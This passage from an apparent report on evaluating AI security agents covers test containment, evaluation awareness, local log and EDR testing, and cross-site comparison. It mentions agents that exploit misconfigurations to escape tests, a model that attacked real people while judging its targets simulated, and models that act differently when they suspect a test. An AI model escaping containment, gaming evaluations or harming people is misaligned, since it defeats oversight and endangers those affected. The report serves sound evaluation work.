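| Allow only listed network addresses, through a monitored gateway | The agent can reach the saved threat intelligence replies and nothing else | Every agent gets the same evidence |
| Build a way to stop the agent quickly | An attempt to reach any other address ends the run | The team needs a rule for scoring stopped runs |
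| Test the controls before relying on them | A colleague tries to get out of the environment before the first run | Setup takes longer |

Several of these measures also make a test more repeatable, so a careful evaluator would do some of this work anyway. The agencies tell evaluators to assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That assumption seems right after the summer's incidents, and it is a reason to set network limits that hold whatever the agent does, with monitoring as a second layer. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that AI companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their agents, because there is too much data for people to review.

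The remaining practices cover what to do when containment fails. Evaluators should check that their monitors work, preserve the evidence, shut down the activity, and strengthen the containment before they resume. They should also tell the people affected and the government, and publish what they learned. The definitions cover near misses as well as incidents, so evaluators should also investigate an agent's failed attempt to leave the test. Before the first run, a SOC should decide who can stop a test and who would call anyone affected outside the organisation.

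### Agents that suspect a test

Even a well-contained test with a sound grader can mislead if the agent acts differently because it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) described how several properties that help people oversee AI are weakening. A Chinese news report on the research, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

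A model can consider whether it is being tested without that changing the result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's own audits found signs in 43% of trajectories that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice by the same model. But cheema notes that Anthropic gives little indication of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.

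The change could make a defensive agent investigate more thoroughly than it would in normal use, which would make its score too high, or take more risks because it believes that nothing is real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model that attacked real people in AISI's test and found that it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A defensive agent that reasons this way might isolate a hospital's server because it assumes that no patients depend on it.

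A SOC can measure part of this effect by running the same tasks in two versions. The first has obvious signs of a test, such as machines called "test-laptop-1", and the second has names, clock times and background activity copied from the SOC's own network. If an agent passes far more often in the first version, the SOC should use the second version's score. If the two scores match, the agent may be unaffected, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

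## Running the test on an organisation's own systems

Realistic names and background activity make a test more convincing, but they don't reproduce the buyer's own network. A hospital that chooses an agent from published scores will connect it to the hospital's log store and EDR product through an account with limited permissions. The log store, the EDR product and the permissions can each raise or lower the agent's score, even if the agent is unchanged.

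### What differs between organisations

| What differs | In the two-laptop case | Effect on the same agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Log format | One product puts a program and its network connection in one record, another in two | The agent may notice the download but blame the wrong program |
| Query language | The agent has to search in a language it knows less well | Failed searches look like poor investigation |
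| Logs collected | The organisation doesn't log sign-ins to the file server | No agent could find the stolen account |
| Security product | The EDR product blocks the download by itself | The agent may get credit for the product's work |
| Network layout | Laptops get a new network address every day | The agent must also look up which laptop had the address at the time |
| Permissions | The agent's account can't read sign-in records | The search comes back empty, and the agent may conclude that nothing happened |
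| Normal activity | Accounting templates start PowerShell from Word every day | The same alert deserves less suspicion |

In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of log format alone. They wrote out the 11 events of a small ransomware case, five of them malicious, and converted them into three formats. The Elastic and Splunk formats keep a program and its network connection in one record, though their field names differ. The osquery format puts them in separate rows that share a process number. A simple rule-based agent detected all five malicious events in every format. It also named the right program or machine for all five in the Elastic and Splunk formats, but for only three in osquery's. A second agent, which joined the rows by process number, got all five right. The osquery rows therefore contained the necessary evidence, but a test that scored only detection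 would have shown no difference between the two agents.

They also ran Claude Opus 4.8 once in each format. It detected and correctly attributed all five events in the Elastic and Splunk formats, but only one in osquery's. A single run on 11 events can't show how often this would happen, but a drop of that size is worth looking for in any local test.

Query languages cause similar trouble. A SOC usually stores and searches its logs in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, and each vendor's SIEM tends to have its own query language. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) found that large models wrote valid queries in KQL, Microsoft's language, but had trouble selecting the right data without a description of the tables. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) found that models did poorly with AQL (IBM's language) and YARA-L (Google's)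 until the scaffold supplied each language's rules. After that, 88% of the queries ran without changes, although a query that runs can still search for the wrong thing. The models in both studies are now old, but even a new model that writes perfect KQL cannot work out a particular hospital's table names from the language alone. If the agent will have a description of the local tables in normal use, it should also have one in the test.

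Missing logs limit the score any agent can reach. *APTInvestBench* presents the same incidents under seven logging conditions. In its main comparison, complete logs contained enough evidence to prove 97.3% of the attacker's actions. Logs from the machines alone contained enough to prove 85.3%, and network logs alone 37.3%.

An average score can stay almost the same while the individual results change. When the benchmark's designers removed the network logs, the agents' reports gave enough evidence for 25.9% of the actions that could still be proved, down slightly from 27.5%. But 35.5% of the actions that the agents had supported with complete logs lost that support, while other actions gained it. Some of this turnover is probably ordinary variation, because the comparison uses separate runs. In at least one case, the agent searched for a web log that was no longer available and never found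 the machine records that would have proved the same action.

Missing permissions can be more dangerous, because the agent may get no sign that anything is missing. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts. The agents could search the surrounding logs in Wazuh, an open-source security product. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the real attack alerts. A search the agent has no permission to run may also return no records.

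What counts as normal activity is the hardest difference between organisations to write down. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that worked on 108 tickets in a university SOC. The agent called 40 of them uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same alert, about a Cloudflare tunnel, which lets people reach a computer from outside the network. "Uncertain" might have been the right answer in a bank, but the university's analysts knew that students often run such tunnels on their own devices. The agent had no tool that could give it this information.

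### A test with a commercial EDR product

Unlike a log store, an EDR product can act by itself. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) built what they describe as the first framework for testing agents that configure a commercial EDR product. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which makes NodeZero, the automated attacker in their study. The company gains if buyers decide they need live attacks to check their security products. However, the study doesn't rank products, and its most important numbers come from Microsoft's logs rather than NodeZero's.

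The lab had eight machines in Microsoft's cloud, seven running Windows and one running Linux. They formed a deliberately vulnerable network called Game of Active Directory. Active Directory is the Microsoft system that many companies use to manage accounts and machines. The network had three separately managed domains, so an attacker had to steal accounts in one to reach the others. Microsoft Defender XDR protected the machines.

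The agent in this study doesn't investigate alerts. It chooses from 26 protective settings, 19 of which are rules that each target one kind of suspicious action. Most settings can block the action, only log it, or be off. Every change has a cost, which stands for the work of checking that it won't disrupt the business. The budget for one round is enough to switch two settings from off to blocking. Each trial has four stages:

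1. **Preflight.** Seven automated checks confirm, for example, that the machines respond, the credentials work and Defender is running. A failed trial can waste up to four hours.
2. **Setup.** The harness gives every machine the same starting configuration. NodeZero then attacks once, before the agent has changed anything, to provide a baseline.
3. **Loop.** The agent reads the results of the last attack and proposes settings. The harness applies them, waits for the machines to restart, launches another attack, and matches NodeZero's records with Defender's. This repeats until no suitable settings remain or the agent has had ten rounds.
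4. **Teardown.** The harness removes the settings, closes the alerts, reconnects isolated machines and resets their risk scores.

Prinos and Brush tested two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Foundation-Sec-8B, a small security model from Cisco. They ran four pairs of trials over nine days in May 2026. Each pair shared a baseline attack, and 16 more attacks followed the agents' changes. In six of the eight trials, the models settled on the same three settings: a rule against stealing passwords from memory, a rule against running commands on other machines, and extra protection for the Windows process that handles sign-ins. In one of those six trials, two of the settings only logged activity and did not block it.

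The table compares blocks made by rules the agents turned on with blocks made by Defender's automatic response, which Microsoft controls. The last column leaves out blocked remote desktop sessions.

| Pair | Model | Blocks by the agent's rules | Blocks by automatic response | Automatic blocks, baseline to last attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 794 | 991 to 305 |
| 1 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 12 | 607 | 991 to 303 |
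| 2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 762 | 111 to 387 |
| 2 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 3 | 1,563 | 111 to 86 |
| 3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| 3 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 6 | 17 | 2 to 12 |
| 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 36 | 71 to 34 |
| 4 | Foundation-Sec-8B | 0 | 926 | 71 to 924 |

The agents' rules account for only 51 of the 4,758 blocks, or about 1%. In the last trial, Foundation-Sec-8B's only choice was to switch off a protection that was already off, which had no effect, yet automatic blocks rose from 71 to 924. An evaluator who compared total blocks before and after would have credited the model with a thirteenfold improvement.

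These results can't show which model defends better, because the models mostly chose the same settings and Defender's behaviour varied far more than the agents' did.

### How old alerts spoiled new runs

In early trials, the product's reaction to one run carried over into the next. Each attack left alerts open in Defender. As these accumulated, Defender rated the lab machines as high risk, and its automatic response became much more aggressive. It restricted user accounts, isolated machines, and stopped NodeZero from stealing passwords and moving between machines so early that several runs in a row produced almost no data. Someone who didn't know about the alerts might have concluded that the agent had made the network almost impossible to attack.

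The alerts and risk scores are in Microsoft's cloud, so restoring the machines from a clean copy doesn't remove them. The teardown stage now clears them through Defender's programming interface, but someone has to release restricted user accounts by hand in the Defender portal.

### Three lessons from the study

Prinos and Brush draw three lessons, about the product's records, its share of the credit, and its changing behaviour.

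Commercial EDR records suit analysts better than experiments. Defender reports a rule's blocks at most once an hour for each process, with the time of the first block. This spares analysts much repetition but makes it hard to match a block to an attack. The rule against password theft fired 55 times and NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal passwords, but these counts don't mean that the rule stopped 15% of the attempts. It never logged a block within a minute of a matching attempt, and 38 of the 55 blocks involved svchost.exe, a standard Windows process, so the rule probably blocked mostly harmless activity. The rule against remote commands fired 47 times against 66 attempts, often on processes that NodeZero had started, so it may have stopped more attacks than Defender reported.

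Prinos and Brush therefore recommend checking the product's records against the attacker's. NodeZero recorded 15 actions that were prevented from running, and Defender recorded a matching block for 13 of them. Prinos and Brush report that 13% of interventions were missing from Defender's records, but that percentage is based on two events.

An evaluator also has to separate the agent's effect from the product's own. The 1% share above is too crude for this, because Defender limits how often it reports a rule's blocks but reports every automatic one. Switching off the automatic response would isolate the agent, but Microsoft's default is full automation, so the result might not apply to a normal installation. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting both contributions side by side and switching components off in turn. The simplest version runs the same attack in all four combinations. Suppose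 an attacker attempts 100 steps, and on average this many fail:

| | Automatic response off | Automatic response on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's settings off | 5 | 60 |
| Agent's settings on | 25 | 68 |

The agent's settings stop 20 more steps when the automatic response is off, but only 8 more when it is on, because the product would have stopped most of the others anyway. A customer that keeps the automatic response on should judge the agent by the 8 additional steps.

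The product's behaviour can also change during the test. Two baseline attacks, run two days apart with none of the agent's settings in place, produced 111 and 991 automatic blocks. Prinos and Brush present this as a change in the automatic response that they did not cause. New types of automatic block appeared during the nine days, which fits that explanation. But both attacks took place before they introduced a full clean-up between runs, so leftover alerts could account for much of the rise. Leftover alerts can't explain everything, though, because the jump from 71 to 924 happened with the clean-up in place.

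The automatic response nearly always restricted the same account, the one through which NodeZero first moved into the network, so a different starting account might have given different results. With this much variation, one baseline attack at the start is not enough. Evaluators should alternate attacks on the agent's configuration with attacks on the unchanged configuration throughout the test.

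The study covers one lab, one attacker and one product. Prinos and Brush also turned off the detection that Defender gets from Microsoft's cloud, because Microsoft can change it at any time. That made the test easier to control but less like a real installation.

### Easier tests that are less like real systems

Open-source security tools avoid many of these problems. Wazuh, for example, follows rules that its operator sets and has no vendor-controlled automatic response, so another team can install the same version and expect it to behave the same way. Tests with such tools can still be demanding. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* found that the outcome depended on the quality of the defending agent's actions, not merely on its presence. But an agent that does well in such a test hasn't had to work alongside a product that isolates machines automatically.

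Tests on simulated networks are even easier to repeat. Cyberwheel, one of the systems reviewed in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), uses the same configuration to build a simulation for training and virtual machines for testing. According to the survey, results from such environments still depend on particular scenarios and on assumptions about what the detectors would catch.

Another option is to test agents on a frozen copy of an organisation's settings. In *Open Security Benchmark*, Engelberg, Arenzon and Goldberg (2026) store the accounts, permissions and settings of an invented company in a database and ask an agent questions such as which former employees can still sign in to cloud services. The company comes in three sizes, from about 75 to about 2,000 employees, so an evaluator can check whether an agent that copes with a small organisation also copes with a larger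 one. Engelberg and colleagues acknowledge that an invented company lacks the constant changes and records of real incidents that a real one has.

Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (2026) that popular simulators also often assume the defender has complete information about the network. Real defenders see only part of it, with errors and delays. Many simulators make agents learn to do what EDR software already does, when a human analyst would simply use the software.

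Logging delays alone could change the result of the two-laptop case. If sign-in records take 20 minutes to reach the log store, an agent that searches immediately will find nothing and may close the case. An agent that searches after they arrive would find the stolen account. A simulator that delivers every record at once would hide this difference.

The West Point paper is based on published research and expert discussion, not a new experiment. Its criticism applies most directly to agents trained by trial and error in a simulator, which often can't work on a network of a different size without retraining. Generative agents that read logs as text don't have this limit. The paper also cites attack agents that succeeded in imitation networks but found nothing on live ones. Those agents used models that their makers have since replaced, so the cases are evidence of a gap between results on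 imitation and live networks, but they don't show how large it is now.

Simulated and open-source tests are still a cheap way to reject weak agents before a local trial.

### The case for real telemetry, and its costs

CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) argues that tests should use real telemetry and be tailored to each customer. A bank and a hospital face different attackers, so one public leaderboard can't serve both. The company also argues that tests based on real attackers' behaviour predict performance better than synthetic ones, but it gives no measurements to support this. CrowdStrike sells EDR software and holds the kind of telemetry it says good tests require, so it would benefit if buyers agreed.

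The Cloudflare alerts at the university show why customer-specific tests are still useful, but a customer can get much of the benefit from its own logs, without CrowdStrike's. Real logs lack the complete answer key that a staged attack provides, so a sensible compromise is to stage attacks amid the organisation's real background activity.

Privacy is a serious objection, because a hosted model's provider receives some of the personal data in the logs. Banstola and colleagues avoided the problem by running open-weight models on a machine inside the SOC. They mostly used a fairly small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so their results provide little evidence about the strongest hosted models. Engelberg and colleagues let an organisation add its own data and answers to their benchmark and run AI graders on its own machines. This keeps data away from an outside grader, but the agent's model also has to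 run locally to keep all the data inside the organisation.

The researchers' agreement with the university also prevented them from releasing the tickets or the agent's code. The agent's prompts and tools would have revealed which attacks the SOC can and cannot detect.

The other objection is cost. The commercial EDR study required a Microsoft 365 E5 licence, a commercial attacking tool and rented machines. Its 20 attacks took one to two hours each, or roughly 20 to 40 hours in total. Few small organisations could justify this for every product update. They can still test an agent on old cases and run it beside their analysts without an attacking tool.

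### A procedure for local use

GAO lists validating tools during deployment as an option but does not specify how an organisation should do it. The following procedure starts with the checks that need the fewest resources and does not allow the agent to act until the end.

For every fact in the answer key, someone should write down which log contains it, how long the organisation keeps that log, how quickly records arrive, and whether the agent's account can read it. They should then run the search by hand through that account. The search tool should give different replies for "no matching records", "no such log" and "no permission", because agents often treat an empty result as a reason to close an alert.

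APTInvestBench provides a simple way to separate missing logs from the agent's own failures:

$$\frac{K}{N} = \frac{R}{N} \times \frac{O}{R} \times \frac{K}{O}$$

N is the number of actions the attacker took, and R is the number that the logs contain enough evidence to prove. O is the number for which the agent's searches returned enough evidence, and K is the number for which its report cites enough. The score is K/N. Suppose an attacker takes 20 actions at a hospital. The logs contain enough evidence to prove 12, the agent's searches return enough for 9, and its report cites enough for 6, so the score is 30%. At a bank whose logs contain enough evidence to prove all 20, the same agent finds enough for 15 and cites enough for 10, so the score is 50%. At both sites, the agent found evidence for 75% of the provable actions and reported two thirds of those, so the difference in scores comes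 entirely from the logs.

The person who maps the data should check combinations of records as well as single ones. With complete logs, 70.1% of the provable actions in APTInvestBench needed at least two records to prove them. For example, one record might show that process 4312 created a file, and another that process 4312 was PowerShell.

**A do-nothing baseline and a known-good solution are both worth running.** For alerts, the do-nothing baseline closes all of them. In the test by Tsegai and colleagues, this would be correct for 1,022 of the 1,247 alerts (82%) but would miss every attack.

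A simple rule is an even better check. In the same test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about failed web requests, and no harmless alert came from either. Escalating every alert from those two rules would catch 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues' design, in which four AI agents gather evidence and challenge each other's conclusions, caught 96.9%. The five common designs missed at least 40.4%, so the new design is clearly better than those five on this test. But the test can't measure how well the new design would do in an organisation where harmless web requests often fail too.

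For a live product, the do-nothing baseline is an attack repeated throughout the test without any changes by the agent. The known-good solution is a setting that definitely stops one of the attacks or, for investigations, the reference solution described earlier. The team should run either solution through the agent's own tools and account, which also tests the local logs and permissions.

A SOC can test an agent by replaying past incidents, for example 20 closed cases that include false alarms and a few cases its analysts first got wrong. The team has to remove anything an analyst could not have seen when the alert arrived, especially the ticket notes, which often contain the answer. A second analyst should check the original verdicts, because the agent's answers will be graded against them.

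Tsegai and colleagues fed recorded logs into a live Wazuh system in their original order and kept the answers outside that system. A SOC can do the same with a test copy of its own SIEM. The SOC should save the logs whenever it closes an interesting case, or they will expire before anyone wants to replay them.

**An organisation can run the agent beside its analysts, with no authority to act.** The university's agent could search logs and look up addresses but couldn't change anything, so a bad run wasted time but did no other harm. Its verdict matched the analyst's on 72 of the 108 tickets, or 67%. On another 29, either the agent or the analyst was uncertain. On the remaining seven, the agent's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign.

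Banstola and colleagues consider only one of those seven a clear error by the agent. In four of the others, the firewall had already dropped suspicious traffic from a large cloud provider. The agent called the traffic malicious, but the analyst called it benign because nothing had got through. Both answers are reasonable, so a SOC should decide before the trial whether a blocked attack counts as malicious.

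Banstola and colleagues make clear that the 67% is not an accuracy figure. The analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and read its report before reaching their own verdicts. The agent's prompts also changed during the trial, so the figure doesn't describe any single version of the agent. Analysts kept at least part of the agent's text on 91% of tickets, which shows they found it useful, but they often kept the text while rejecting its conclusion.

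Showing analysts the agent's verdict can make them less careful. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), analysts who used an agent were less diligent about emails that it labelled harmless, and agreed with it much more often than a control group did. A SOC that wants to measure accuracy should therefore freeze the agent, give it a random sample of alerts, and hide its verdicts until the analysts have recorded theirs. Someone else should settle the disagreements and check a sample of the agreements, because the agent and the analyst can make the same mistake. A few weeks of ordinary alerts may include no real intrusion, so the SOC should also stage some.

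**An agent needs retesting after any change of model, scaffold or product.** A SOC should rerun the replays whenever the model or prompt changes. After a change to the EDR product, the log format or the agent's permissions, it should first repeat the data checks and the known-good solution, because a lower score may have nothing to do with the agent. It should also run a few replays and a do-nothing baseline every month to catch unannounced changes. A different do-nothing result probably means that the product or the network has changed, while a change in the agent's result alone is more likely to come from the model or scaffold. After a major change, an agent with authority to isolate machines should lose it until it passes the tests again.

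## Comparing results between organisations

A local test shows a hospital how an agent performs on the hospital's own systems. If a bank then reports a higher score for the same agent, the hospital can't tell whether the difference is due to better logs, easier cases or chance. To find out, the two organisations need to run some of the same tasks.

### Anchor tasks and a local set

Anchor tasks are tasks that every organisation runs to make its other results comparable. Each organisation runs them from the same sealed package, with the same agent, grader and limits. It then runs local tasks, built from its own cases, on its own systems. It reports the two scores separately, each with its run record. Averaging them would hide how organisations compare, and an organisation could raise its average by adding easy local tasks.

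Suppose the bank and the hospital each run the same agent on 20 anchor tasks and 20 local tasks, five times per task:

| Site | Anchor tasks | Local tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Hospital | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The equal anchor scores suggest that both sites ran the agent in much the same way. If the hospital had set a tighter limit on turns, for example, its anchor score would probably have dropped too. The 25-point gap therefore probably comes from the local tasks or systems. The hospital's intrusions may be harder to investigate, or its logs may hold less of the evidence.

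These scores can't show whether the hospital's intrusions or its systems lowered its local score. The anchor package includes its own logs, so a gap in the hospital's sign-in records would lower its local score but not its anchor score. The hospital can check how many of the attacker's actions it could prove from its logs, as described earlier. The sites could also swap tasks. If the bank stages the hospital's intrusions on its own network and the agent scores 0.75 there, the hospital's systems are the more likely cause.

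The scores need error bars to show whether the gap is real. This calculation uses the variances of the example agent from earlier (B = 0.10 between tasks, W = 0.14 between runs). Both sites run the same anchor tasks, so only variation between runs matters, and the difference between the two anchor scores has a standard error of 5.3 points. The true anchor rates could differ by about 10 points in either direction. The local tasks differ between the sites, so the choice of tasks adds uncertainty, and the 95% range for the 25-point gap is 3 to 47 points. With only 10 local tasks at each site, the range would be −6 to 56, which includes zero, so the two kinds of case might be equally hard.

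Anchor scores can also help the hospital decide which other agents to try. On the log-odds scale, the hospital's local tasks are harder than the anchor tasks by

$$\log\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \log\frac{0.50}{0.50} = 0.41$$

If another agent scores 0.70 on the anchor tasks at a third site, its log-odds are 0.85. Subtracting 0.41 gives 0.44, or a success rate of about 61%. This forecast assumes the hospital's tasks are harder by the same amount for both agents. An agent that struggles with the hospital's query language would do worse than forecast, so the forecast is good enough for making a shortlist but can't replace the local test.

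### Measuring the spread between laboratories

Even with identical tasks, different sites may get different scores. An interlaboratory trial measures how much they differ. The method is common in chemistry and materials testing: an organiser sends the same sample to several laboratories, each laboratory measures it several times, and the organiser splits the total variance into two parts:

$$s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2$$

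Here s_r is the spread between repeated tests in one laboratory, s_L is the spread between laboratories after removing the effect of chance, and s_R is the expected spread between single tests from different laboratories.

Suppose five laboratories each run a test four times, and each test consists of five runs of the 20 anchor tasks. Within a laboratory, test scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. The laboratories' average scores are 55, 58, 60, 62 and 65, which have a variance of 14.5. Random variation within laboratories accounts for 4²/4 = 4 of that, which leaves 10.5 for real differences between laboratories. The standard deviation between laboratories, s_L, is therefore 3.2 points, and the combined standard deviation, s_R, is 5.1. Two tests in the same laboratory should differ by no more than about 11 points 95% of the time, and two tests in different laboratories by no more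 than about 14. A buyer comparing two vendors' scores from different laboratories should ignore any gap smaller than 14 points. That threshold is approximate because five laboratories give only a rough estimate of s_L.

For agents, the organiser also has to decide what counts as the sample. If every laboratory gets the same sealed package, the trial measures the effect of their equipment, staff and the model provider's service. If each laboratory instead builds the test itself from a written description, the trial also measures the effect of all their design choices. The second kind of trial is the relevant one when two teams each use their own harness and both claim to have run the same benchmark.

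### The 2025 exercise: people who marked the same work differently

Government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have come closest to running such trials on agents. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its third exercise, which was held in 2025 and was the first on agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the other hacking skills.

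In the fraud and leakage part, the Singapore institute ran the main tests, and institutes from several countries, including Singapore, marked the results. The main tests therefore measure how much marking varies between institutes, but not how much results vary when different institutes run the same test. France and Korea also ran variations with other models and settings. The institutes translated 156 tasks from English into eight other languages, and speakers of each language read what the agents had done.

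The markers disagreed about what counts as harm, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some markers forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily chose "not applicable". Two AI judges also marked the work. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. In a typical dispute, an agent began carrying out a malicious request and then paused to ask a question. The human markers failed the agent because it had started the task, but some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

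Three members ran the hacking tests: the UK's AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) also describes the AI Office's role. The three institutes gave two open-weight models ten attempts at each task in Cybench and in Intercode, a set of 79 hacking tasks. They first ran both benchmarks with common settings to align their set-ups, then divided up the variations in temperature, prompts, tools and token limits. This let them test more variations than if each institute had repeated everything, but the main report gives no figure for how closely their scores agreed.

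The choice of benchmark affected the success rate far more than any setting did. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect, partly because the agents worked around missing tools, for example by running Python from the command line. Organisations that want comparable results should therefore agree on tasks before prompts. However, the variations tested were mild, and earlier sections gave examples of much larger effects from changing the scaffold.

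Faults in the tasks threaten comparisons more. In one Intercode task, both models failed all ten attempts. In the attempt the team examined, the agent tried to download a file from the internet, but the test machine couldn't find the address, although the file opened in a web browser. A site with different network settings might have got a different score from the same model. Another task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for typical error messages found signs of such problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

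Seah and colleagues' report also contains a small error that shows why sites should exchange data as well as conclusions. Its detailed results show that higher temperatures lowered Model E's scores and left Model F's largely unchanged, but its list of key findings swaps the two models.

### The 2026 exercise: one set of scenarios, two test systems

A second exercise was much closer to an interlaboratory trial. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore and Korea institutes each ran the same 12 office scenarios ten times on each of the same three models. The institutes used the same marking criteria and AI judge, but each built its own test system.

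Each institute contributed six scenarios. In one of the Korean scenarios, which resembles a defender's job, the agent looks up vulnerabilities in a database, opens security issues and writes a summary report. It must keep internal addresses, credentials and exploit details out of anything public. The models met 97% to 100% of the criteria for doing the job correctly, but only 10% of their runs met every safety criterion.

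The table shows how many of 60 runs were both fully correct and fully safe. The Singapore institute's percentages exclude 17 runs that hit a limit before finishing, but the table counts these as failures.

| Scenarios from | Model | Singapore's test system | Korea's test system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 10 | 9 |
| Singapore | B | 35 | 21 |
| Singapore | C | 14 | 16 |
| Korea | A | 12 | 12 |
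| Korea | B | 20 | 19 |
| Korea | C | 10 | 11 |

On this measure, five of the six pairs are within two runs of each other, and both institutes rank the models in the same order on each set of scenarios. This is better agreement than Baek and colleagues' conclusion suggests, which is that the differences show how hard it is to reproduce results with independently built systems. Part of the published disagreement comes from the treatment of unfinished runs. On the Korean scenarios, Model B's published scores are 36.4% and 31.7%, but they become 33.3% and 31.7% when unfinished runs count as failures.

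The exception is Model B on Singapore's scenarios, where the scores differ by 23 points. The standard error of that difference is at most 9 points, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. The model was about equally safe in both systems, so nearly all of the difference is in correctness. It completed the most tasks of the three models in Singapore's system and the fewest in Korea's, so a buyer who cared only about correctness would have chosen a different model depending on which institute ran the test.

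Nobody knows what caused the gap, because the two systems differed in several ways. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps, while Korea stopped one after 150 messages. Some of Korea's tools were live services, but Singapore's were all imitations or local copies. An AI model played the user in both systems, but the agent talked to it directly in Singapore's and had to call it as a tool in Korea's. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, mostly with Model B, the simulated user started behaving like an assistant, though this didn't seem to affect the scores. The institutes deliberately kept the differences between their systems to see whether the same failures would appear under different conditions. To explain the gap, one institute could rerun Model B, adopting the other's choices one at a time.

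The exercise suggests a remedy for the disputes over marking. Each scenario had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, worded as facts where possible, such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email". This leaves a marker much less to interpret than a question about harm. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the AI judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The tasks and models differed from those of 2025, so the high agreement can't be attributed to the wording alone.

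Most of the remaining disputes were about how one failure affects the next mark. In one run, the agent had to summarise a list of issues without revealing secrets, but it read only the issues' titles. The judge passed it on safety because it had revealed nothing. The human marker chose "not applicable" because the agent had never seen the secrets. On Singapore's scenarios, 2.1% of Model A's safety criteria were marked not applicable in one system and 12.8% in the other. An agent that gives up early can look safe, so sites that compare safety scores should also publish how often the agent reached the risky step.

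Security teams can adopt a low-effort precaution from both exercises. Before the first scored run, markers at every site should mark the same ten or so trajectories, compare their marks and rewrite any criterion they marked differently.

### What the official guidance asks for

Three documents from 2026 give general guidance on testing AI, and none is specific to cyber defence.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft of NIST AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026. The draft covers tests of language models and agents that software can run and score. NIST asks evaluators to define their objective, choose benchmarks that fit it, run the tests carefully, and analyse and report the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff, but NIST also wants it to help people who buy AI. According to Princeton University's comment on the draft, NIST advises evaluators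 to design tests that are comparable, resemble real use and keep costs under control. It also advises them to report uncertainty, consider publishing results for individual tasks, and qualify their claims. The document still seems to be a draft, since the network's July 2026 guidance cites the January version.

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. Its most useful point for comparisons between sites is the distinction between producing answers and grading them. Grading should always use the same criteria and the same grader, but prompts and settings can vary if the aim is to find out the most a model can do. By this rule, two hospitals could each adapt an agent's prompts to their own log store and still compare results if they shared a grader and disclosed the changes.

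The network also tells evaluators to keep the tasks they use for tuning separate from those behind the final score. It suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for first experiments, then 70% to 80% of the remaining tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, but says the number of tasks matters more than the percentage. This is important for security teams because a SOC with 50 tasks would have only about 10 to 15 for the final score. With 10 tasks and five runs of each, the example agent's score would be uncertain by about 22 points either way. A small team should therefore tune on a handful of tasks and keep most of its tasks for the final score.

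The document's scope excludes agent evaluations, building new tests and interpreting results. It says that many of its practices still apply to agents, but for scaffolds, isolation and reliability it refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2 and the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues. A SOC that wants to compare agents across sites needs guidance on all the omitted topics.

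NIST took a different approach in August with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which presents the draft of NIST AI 200-2. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework gives an organisation a four-stage method for building its own test instead of recommending one. According to a commentary in Corporate Compliance Insights, the organisation first states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them, then defines what to measure and constructs the assessment. The later stages cover carrying out the measurements and deciding what the evidence means.

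The finished assessment consists of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. If a SOC wants to let an agent close low-priority alerts, the events might be a replay of old cases and a staged intrusion. The tools might include a script that checks the agent's list of affected machines, and the blocks might be missed attacks, false alarms and time to a verdict. Another SOC could follow the same four stages and end up with entirely different events and blocks, so the framework alone doesn't make their results comparable.

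### One common test or many tailored ones

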